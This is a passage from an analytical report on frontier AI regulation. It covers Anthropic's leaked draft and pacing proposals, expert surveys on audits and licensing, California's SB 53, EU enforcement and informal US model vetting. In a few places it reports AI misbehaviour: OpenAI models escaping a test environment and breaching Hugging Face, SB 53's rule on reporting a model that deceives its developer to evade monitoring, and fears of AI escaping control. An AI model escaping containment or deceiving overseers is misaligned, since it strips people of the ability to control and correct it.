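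Poor execution could explain why the preemption text went further than the framework, and Anthropic's quick promise to revise it supports this explanation. But poor execution does not explain the reliance on courts, which Amodei still defends. The spokesperson's first response also makes it less plausible that the whole text was a rough exercise nobody had endorsed.

| Fact | Explanations it fits |
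|---|---|
| Only a court could block a model | Fear of abuse, commercial interest, compromise |
| Evaluators could certify themselves | Commercial interest, poor execution, and possibly fear of abuse |
| States could not suspend a model | Commercial interest, compromise, poor execution |
| The preemption text went beyond the framework | Commercial interest, compromise, poor execution |
| The draft was weaker than a bipartisan bill | Fear of abuse, commercial interest, poor execution |
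| Anthropic promised to narrow preemption after the leak | Poor execution, or a wish to limit the embarrassment |

Commercial interest appears in most rows partly because almost any weakness in a safety bill saves developers money, so the count is weak evidence of motive. The reliance on courts is probably sincere, since Anthropic proposed it publicly before the June restrictions, kept to it under criticism, and had concrete reasons to worry. The evaluator provisions look worse, because Anthropic knew the risk and had published remedies, and nothing Cimino or Amodei has said about compromise or haste explains why the draft left those remedies out. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. That seems a fair description of the draft, but it is harder to apply to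 the rest of Anthropic's proposals.

### The November pacing proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, about six weeks after the leak. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay outlined five kinds of regulation and promoted Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some, but that the proposals were poorly received outside the company.

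The essay proposes more requirements than either the framework or the leaked draft. Developers would have to assess their own risks and accept mandatory testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could block training as well as releases if it considered them too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

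The waiting period would hurt Anthropic more than any other provision. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up between a third and a half of each cycle. Its researchers could keep working with older models, so progress would slow by less than that. Rivals would face the same wait, but a company that relies heavily on its own models for research would lose more. Supporting such a rule is better evidence of sincerity than supporting evaluators who certify themselves.

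The idea of pacing predates the backlash. Amodei published a first essay on it in September, and Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether such new ideas could become legislation. Their absence from the leaked draft is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic privately opposed them. The backlash may have had more influence on Anthropic's position on preemption. In June, Anthropic would have accepted preemption in exchange for a rigorous federal law, but in December Amodei said that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor, leaving states free to go further.

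Amodei is unsure whether Anthropic will draft legislation again. He says it will instead support bills or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they fit its published ideas. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act already leaves stronger state laws in force, which is consistent with Amodei's new position on preemption. Legislators could ask Anthropic whether it also accepts the July version's licensed evaluators and emergency orders and, if not, what wording it would support.

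## What safety researchers and governance scholars outside the companies say

One way to test a company's objection is to check whether people who don't sell AI models share it. Surveys of experts and the arguments of individual scholars show much more support for some of the companies' objections than for others.

### What experts supported in surveys

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) ran the first detailed survey while companies were still asking for regulation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey ran from April 26 to May 8, 2023, and 51 people replied. On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed that labs should have third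 parties audit their models.

The 25 respondents from AI labs supported the practices more strongly than the 13 academics and the 13 people from civil society did. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.54 among lab respondents, 1.16 among academics and 1.36 among people from civil society. The lab respondents evidently considered the practices reasonable, at least when nobody was proposing to require them.

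Lab staff were less supportive of notifying a government before deploying a powerful model (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society) and of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities. That would fit a preference for safety measures that the labs themselves control. But neither gap was statistically significant, and the groups were so small that a few unusual answers could have produced both. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement; "third-party audits" are easier to support than a bill that says who pays the auditor.

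These respondents were specialists in AGI safety and governance, so most probably already took the danger seriously. Broader groups are more divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, but were not asked which laws would help.

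*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked 4,260 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. That figure doesn't measure how many accept the companies' premise that AI could cause a catastrophe, because respondents could give only their greatest worry. Some of the 11% who named malicious use, for example, may have been thinking of biological weapons. Still, a typical AI researcher is not a good stand-in for someone who shares that premise.

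Forecasts suggest that many experts expect harm on the scale that the new laws address. In May and June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050.

### Audits in theory and in practice

Two surveys asked about specific measures and reached nearly opposite results. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Only 7.9% of them, or six people, worked in industry. The experts considered four types of risk separately, so support for each measure varied:

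| Measure | Share who agreed it would effectively reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Red lines, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

The last measure is the closest to a blocking power, and it still had majority support for every type of risk.

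Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts about 11 legal and policy approaches in January and February 2025. The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, but were not very optimistic about any of the approaches. Over three rounds, they became more sceptical that most were feasible.

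The two results conflict less than they appear to. Uuk and colleagues asked their experts to assume that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Romanosky and colleagues asked whether each approach was desirable and feasible, just as a new administration was taking office in Washington. Someone could consistently believe that a well-run audit would reduce the risk and that the US government would not set one up. Companies that praise outside testing but oppose a particular mandate often make the same two claims.

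Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI are common outside industry. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, report that 53% of the AI experts whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2024 had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Experts at universities and at companies held similar views. But 60% of the university experts lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Many academics would therefore agree with a company that doubts the regulator, but far fewer with one that asks legislators to trust its own judgment.

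These experts distrusted regulators, but that did not lead them to oppose regulation. More of them worried about the government doing too little than about it going too far.

The most recent evidence comes from a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted between April 30 and July 15, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). About three-quarters gave model testing one of the top two ratings for effectiveness against catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure. Of the 42 who answered a section on cybersecurity, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reached advanced hacking capabilities, and 93% favoured some regulatory standard.

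The 93% of survey respondents who favored regulation disagreed over its form. Some 36% preferred federal minimum rules plus rules for each sector, 31% preferred sector rules alone, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes the 93% as supporting "mandatory regulations", which goes further than their answers. The institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that the survey closed just before the breach of Hugging Face, so support may have grown since.

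Experts in these surveys did not have to choose between a licence and a blocking power, or between strict liability and reasonable care. The best evidence on those questions is what individual experts have argued.

### Control at the source or resilience elsewhere

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's models, favours strong control before release. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), he, Geoffrey Hinton and others wrote that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it if the systems showed worrying abilities. Bengio also supported SB 1047. The International AI Safety Report, which he leads, is more neutral and sets out both sides of the evidence dilemma that Shah and colleagues describe. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee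 on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes that passage.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with Bengio about the danger and the remedy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because organizations take decades to adapt. They group licensing with other attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. They argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that a society that relies on them is badly exposed when they fail.

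Some researchers outside the companies prefer to make society more resilient by strengthening the defences an attacker must still get past after getting help from a model, such as software patching and the screening of orders for genetic material. This is partly because, they argue, a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email can be marketing or the start of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what its link does.

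Companies that oppose licensing can cite this work, but most frontier developers reject its main premise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligent AI will escape human control, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that it might. A company that expects loss of control needs a different reason to oppose a licence. The resilience argument also fits some dangers better than others. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for the models that businesses use, but it did not help Hugging Face in July 2026, when the models came from a developer's own test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor do want binding rules, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

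Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, allowing only a few approved organizations to develop it would give them enormous power over everyone else. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that many people could build defences and spot abuses.

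Many foreign policy experts share the worry about concentrated power. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% of respondents expect frontier labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and that regulatory capture was among respondents' top concerns. Only 5% expect courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. But these experts feared that the labs would gain power over governments, which could be a reason to oppose a licence that protects the labs or to want much stronger oversight of them.

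Howard's argument is also awkward for the leading developers to use, because the power Howard worries about would be theirs and the remedy is open development, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models closed. It suits a company such as Meta better, when that company publishes its best models. Bengio's side also has a strong reply, which is that if a model could help kill millions of people, giving everyone a copy spreads the power to attack as well as the power to defend.

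### Dean Ball's changing views

Dean Ball, a policy writer, attacked SB 1047 in early 2024 as a threat to AI development in California, but later supported some regulation. By April 2025, Ball (2025) had proposed a system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

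Later in 2025, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI companies themselves. That August, Ball praised the drafters of SB 53 for respecting technical reality and showing some restraint.

Ball appears to have objected to SB 1047's design. Ball criticized particular features of the bill, offered fairly detailed alternatives, and praised SB 53 when legislators took a different approach. But SB 53 also requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so Ball could praise it without changing position much. Ball worked in the White House for part of 2025 and now works at OpenAI, so Ball's current views no longer count as outside opinion.

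Ball's certification proposal and Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would both protect developers from some lawsuits over misuse. Ball's proposal would require a developer to satisfy an outside body that the government supervises, whereas the Illinois bill would let it qualify by publishing its own safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI could have found outside support for a legal shield that required more of developers.

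### What California's experts recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom had said that California's rules needed to rest on empirical analysis of AI systems. The group published its report in June 2025.

The group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting incidents. It also wanted independent evaluation of models, with legal protection for researchers who test them in good faith. It considered training compute useful for setting thresholds but advised combining it with other measures. It did not call for licensing or strict liability, and took no position on any particular bill.

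The group's main reason was that developers know far more about their models than legislators do. If the state makes developers share that information, it can write better rules later and avoid getting stuck with poor early ones. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's "trust but verify" approach into law.

Verification was the hardest part to get into law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the experts' report in proposing to add annual third-party audits. The audits would have checked only whether a developer followed its own protocol, and they would not have begun until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended, and the final law did not require audits.

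The report therefore gives companies good support for starting with transparency and for not relying on compute alone, but none for being the only judges of their own safety.

### Which objections outsiders share

| Company objection | Support outside the companies |
|---|---|
| A list of tests written into a statute will go out of date | Wide, but the same people usually want someone else to keep the tests current |
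| A permanent compute threshold is a poor measure of danger | Wide, though many would keep compute as a first filter |
| The government lacks expertise | Wide, but usually as a reason to build expertise or use outside evaluators |
| Licensing would concentrate power | Contested |
| Strict liability for misuse goes too far | Contested |
| A federal law should override state laws | Contested |
| Mandatory audits are premature or unworkable | Contested; many experts support audits in principle but doubt the government could mandate them well |
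| Even disclosure and incident reporting go too far | Mainly trade groups |
| Publishing a safety plan should protect a careless developer from lawsuits | Mainly industry |

Outsiders who agree with a company about a problem often draw a different conclusion from it. The clearest example is the shortage of government expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that governments do not usually carry out audits themselves and gives reasons to prefer private auditors, but it still argues for rigorous audits of frontier developers, with the government setting standards and punishing violations. A company that argues only that the government can't do this work leaves out the role that outsiders still give it.

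Safety researchers and governance scholars disagree about liability. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and his colleagues wanted developers to be accountable for harm they could reasonably foresee and prevent, which is close to the reasonable care standard. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, favours strict liability and compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite. The Future of Life Institute adds that victims cannot realistically prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's labs. A company that prefers reasonable care therefore has respectable support, but it should have an answer to this problem of proof, such as a duty to keep records and hand them over.

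Some outsiders also turn to the courts because they doubt that Congress will pass anything better. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes regulating AI before harm occurs as controversial and hard to design, and explores lawsuits as another way to reduce the risk. Because liability is one of the main alternatives to licensing, a company that objects to licensing as too difficult will find it hard to justify opposing liability as well.

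Outsiders' views on preemption mostly follow their views on regulation in general. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must override state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Safety groups have mostly opposed preemption unless the federal law is strong. Both sides accept that fifty sets of rules would cost more to follow than one, but they disagree about how much protection to give up for uniformity.

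Outside experts come closest to agreeing on disclosure. Romanosky and colleagues' sceptical panel considered incentives to disclose risks one of the two best options, Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reporting, and the American Enterprise Institute, which opposes licensing, would start with transparency. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that governments can still do a lot to pass measures designed to gather evidence. A trade group that opposes even these measures has little support from the outside experts.

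### How independent the outsiders are

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict regulation and funded the 2026 national security survey. Three of the six researchers on the survey by Uuk and colleagues worked there. That could have affected which experts took part and which measures they rated, though it does not make the answers wrong. Saeri and colleagues were funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has a less obvious interest in American AI laws.

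Some major donors also have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has funded much of the research on AI governance, including work at the centre that ran the 2023 survey. When researchers with this funding agree with Anthropic, that is weaker evidence than it appears. But safety groups harshly criticized Anthropic's leaked draft, so having a donor in common does not guarantee agreement.

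Some of the sceptics also have a stake in the outcome. Howard now runs Answer.AI, a company that builds on open models and would suffer if they disappeared. Hooker worked for an AI developer when she argued against compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler did not, so their narrower criticism of the thresholds is better evidence.

People also move between the two groups. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report, is now at Anthropic, according to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*. Two of that report's other authors have gone to Coefficient Giving. An expert who hopes to work at a frontier developer might avoid recommending a rule that its executives hate, and nobody outside could tell. People who leave the companies can bring valuable knowledge with them. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leadership on policy before leaving to found AVERI, which promotes independent audits. He knows from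 working inside a developer what an auditor would need to see.

For these reasons, asking which positions an expert's interests favor is better than sorting experts into independent and compromised. An expert who argues against those interests is persuasive, such as a scholar with industry funding who supports strict audits or a safety campaigner who admits that a popular safety bill is badly drafted. Ball's criticism of SB 1047 would be more persuasive if Ball had never joined OpenAI, though he joined more than a year after the bill failed.

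Experience running safety programmes on frontier models gives companies one advantage over nearly all of these people. Amodei relies on Anthropic's experience to argue that fixed requirements waste effort. The national security practitioners confirm this gap in experience. One complained of dependence on industry voices and "no independent capacity for evaluation", according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Others worried that companies could exploit the gap to shape policy for profit.

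A developer's experience matters much more for some objections than for others. The developer probably knows better than a professor how long a biological weapons test takes or how many engineers an audit would occupy, but it has no special knowledge of whether victims should have to prove negligence or whether Congress should override state law. Companies can usually share the experience that is relevant. Anthropic could publish how many hours each part of its safety policy took and which parts changed a decision about a model, and outside experts could then check whether anything like 95% of the effort was wasted.

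## How the first binding rules have worked

Many of the companies' objections are predictions that outsiders can check without running a frontier model. Companies and their allies have said that regulation would drive developers away, delay releases, burden small firms and give officials power they would abuse. Critics of disclosure-only laws have predicted that companies would respond with boilerplate. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August. In June, the US government also began deciding case by case which models companies could release, with no statute saying how to decide.

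### What California's SB 53 requires

Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

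Other information goes only to the government. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request.

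SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and a monthly update on what the company is doing about them. An engineer who works on something else and discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law and so is little help if the danger is legal. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, one of the late changes that prompted the title of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

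Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. Even $10 million was far below the fine needed in the earlier liability example, so SB 53 probably depends more on embarrassment than on fines. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough", as ARI notes.

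### What the first year showed

Outsiders have no official figures on how well companies have complied. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must give the legislature anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, but the first summaries are not due until January 1, 2027.

The November 2026 Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues is mainly a guide for officials who still have basic choices to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They conclude that, for that purpose, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

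The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why incident reporting needs improvement. SB 53 did not cover it because nobody died or was injured. An earlier version of the bill defined some incidents more broadly, but legislators narrowed those definitions to cases of actual harm to satisfy opponents. Developers must still report one kind of incident even if it harms nobody, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law does not require reports of some other near misses, such as a model theft that has not yet led to any injury.

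The confidential summaries on internal models could fill part of this gap, since the OpenAI models that escaped were in a test environment. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what such reports should contain. They suggest that developers describe the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards, and who oversees them. Without a standard like this, a company could probably meet its duty with a summary too general to be useful. Legislators also dropped a requirement to publish these assessments, so outside researchers cannot point out what is missing.

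The published frameworks provide better evidence, because anyone can compare one version with the next. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. For eight of the revisions, the company had published an account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

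The companies' accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. That figure includes changes a company had only hinted at, for example by saying that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive without saying which ones. The accounts did not even hint at 30% of the material changes. They failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

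Across all twelve revisions, the companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments, strengthened fewer than 80, and added 173 new ones. Several thresholds lost the numbers that made them checkable. Google DeepMind had described one dangerous level of AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version mentions only "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

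SB 53 seems to have made little difference. Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions they completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five they completed afterwards. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, neither difference means much, but a large improvement would probably have been visible. The figures are also little evidence that the law made companies vaguer, since they were already loosening their frameworks before it applied.

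However, Zhu mostly studied companies' standing safety policies, which are not always the documents that SB 53 governs. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and calls its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Zhu's comparison uses the voluntary policy. Without Anthropic, the later figure is still 67%, because the other companies failed to identify 102 of 153 changes.

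A weakness of SB 53 is that it can hold a company only to what it writes in its legal framework, so a cautious company will put its more ambitious promises somewhere else. Anthropic has both a legal framework and a separate voluntary policy. In December 2025, it said SB 53 would ensure that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. In 2026, it made 86 material changes to its voluntary policy and did not clearly identify 58 of them in its account of the revision. Anthropic did explain at length why it was loosening its commitments, and it is the only developer in the study that usually publishes a marked-up copy of its changes, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

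Zhu's percentages are also less precise than they look. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. But their totals were within a few percentage points of Zhu's, and they also found that most changes to existing commitments weakened those commitments.

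SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list which commitments it changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. This would take very little work, because staff already know what they edited and software can mark the changes. A developer that supports transparency would find it hard to object to the proposal's design.

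### The European Union's first months of enforcement

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order the company to fix a problem and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model and that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

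The office may not have enough people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An equal split would provide three people for each of the twelve developers in Zhu's study.

The AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on August 24. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office acted quickly for a new regulator, but the requests do not show whether it will test models thoroughly or order a company to change one.

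The Hugging Face breach happened just before the AI Office gained these powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Institute for Law & AI says OpenAI reported it to the office. Both accounts could be right if the blog post came first, or if the office did not tell Parliament. Europe had a channel for reporting the breach, whereas SB 53 did not require a report.

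Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also send the office each update to their safety framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that the office could use these documents to measure undisclosed changes itself. That would give companies a reason to write better changelogs long before any of them faced a fine.

### What New York and Illinois will add

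New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's usual 15 days, but it has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS. Its effects will be hard to isolate because the same companies already publish frameworks for California.

Illinois's SB 315 should be more informative because it requires outside audits, but these do not start until 2028. Until then, the law cannot settle whether the field lacks the auditors and methods to do them, as the trade groups claim.

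### Informal approval by the federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 asking officials to design a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

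Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, and Fable 5, the version for the public. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for people who were not US citizens, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, possibly because it had no reliable way to check its users' citizenship. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

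OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, because the government had asked it not to launch more widely. The company told the government who the partners were. It said this kind of vetting should not become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

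These delays were short compared with the months that drug approval takes. But officials handled only a few models and did not have to apply any published standard. A licensing agency with a queue of applications could take much longer. The companies also had no deadline to plan around. Losing Fable without warning may have been worse for a business customer that had built a product on it than waiting longer for its launch.

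The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Because of this secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether the interventions worked, including whether officials had found a serious danger in Fable or what had changed by the time it returned. The case for a licence depends heavily on how many dangerous models a regulator would catch, and the events of June provide almost no evidence about that.

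They provide more evidence about arbitrary decisions. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that an administration with the power to vet models could extract concessions from the companies. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of its models. Sources with quite different politics also described it as de facto licensing, including the Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

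There is strong evidence that officials acted without clear rules, but weaker evidence that they were retaliating against Anthropic. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, which makes the suspicion reasonable. However, it also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had a Defense Department contract and no comparable dispute. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. There is no public evidence that officials demanded political concessions, but a secret process would make such demands hard to discover.

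The episode is a poor test of statutory licensing. A licensing law can set standards and deadlines, require officials to give reasons, and let a company appeal. The companies had none of these protections in June, partly because Congress had not created a licensing system. As Just Security explains, the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a law authorizing it. It instead used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and are badly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for anyone to use. Fable was also already on the market, so its removal was closer to a product recall than to approval before release.

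Companies that oppose licensing because officials might abuse it may realistically face an unwritten licensing requirement instead, with no right of appeal. Some people in the industry seem to have noticed this. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes some of them as yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation.

A separate article in Just Security argues that the order's plan for a government benchmark to measure when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous would be a solid basis for a mandatory system. The article also criticizes the administration for refusing to make the reviews binding.

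### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | What has happened | What nobody can judge yet |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will leave | Large developers kept releasing models in the EU | Whether a law much stricter than SB 53 would drive them out of a state |
| Rules will delay releases | No strong evidence that the EU AI Act did so up to May 2026; informal US action caused delays of 12 and 19 days | The effect of EU enforcement since August |
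| Small firms will suffer | SB 53 exempts nearly all of them | The effect of the EU's lower threshold, and any indirect effects |
| Disclosure will become boilerplate | Companies left many changes out of their accounts, and some thresholds became vaguer, but this began before SB 53 | Whether the confidential reports to California are any better |
| Officials will abuse their power | Federal officials acted without published rules; retaliation is unproven | Whether standards and appeals would prevent abuse |

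The best evidence on delay comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, so companies are right that regulation can delay models. But the main cause was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data.

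GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties already applied, companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Europe or the United States. But they could not yet be fined under the Act, and they may become more cautious now that they can. Comparing the two markets also cannot detect a delay that affects both. If SB 53's paperwork held up a launch by a week, the model would arrive a week late in both places, and the comparison would show no delay.

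Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the data. It also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing legal uncertainty. Its conduct fits its complaint about European regulation in general but is weaker support for its complaint about the code, because data protection law is separate from the code and applies to Meta whether or not it signs.

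The prediction that developers would leave California has barely been tested. OpenAI made it about SB 1047, which never became law. SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing, so they would gain little by moving. A law with compulsory evaluations or large penalties would be a much better test, although it would probably apply to any company offering its models in the state, wherever its offices were.

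SB 53 also provides little evidence about how regulation affects small firms, because legislators designed it to avoid them. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. A smaller developer that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to report critical incidents, but its public report only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so Europe is the better place to look for a burden on small developers. A useful study would count the staff hours these developers spend answering the AI Office's requests.
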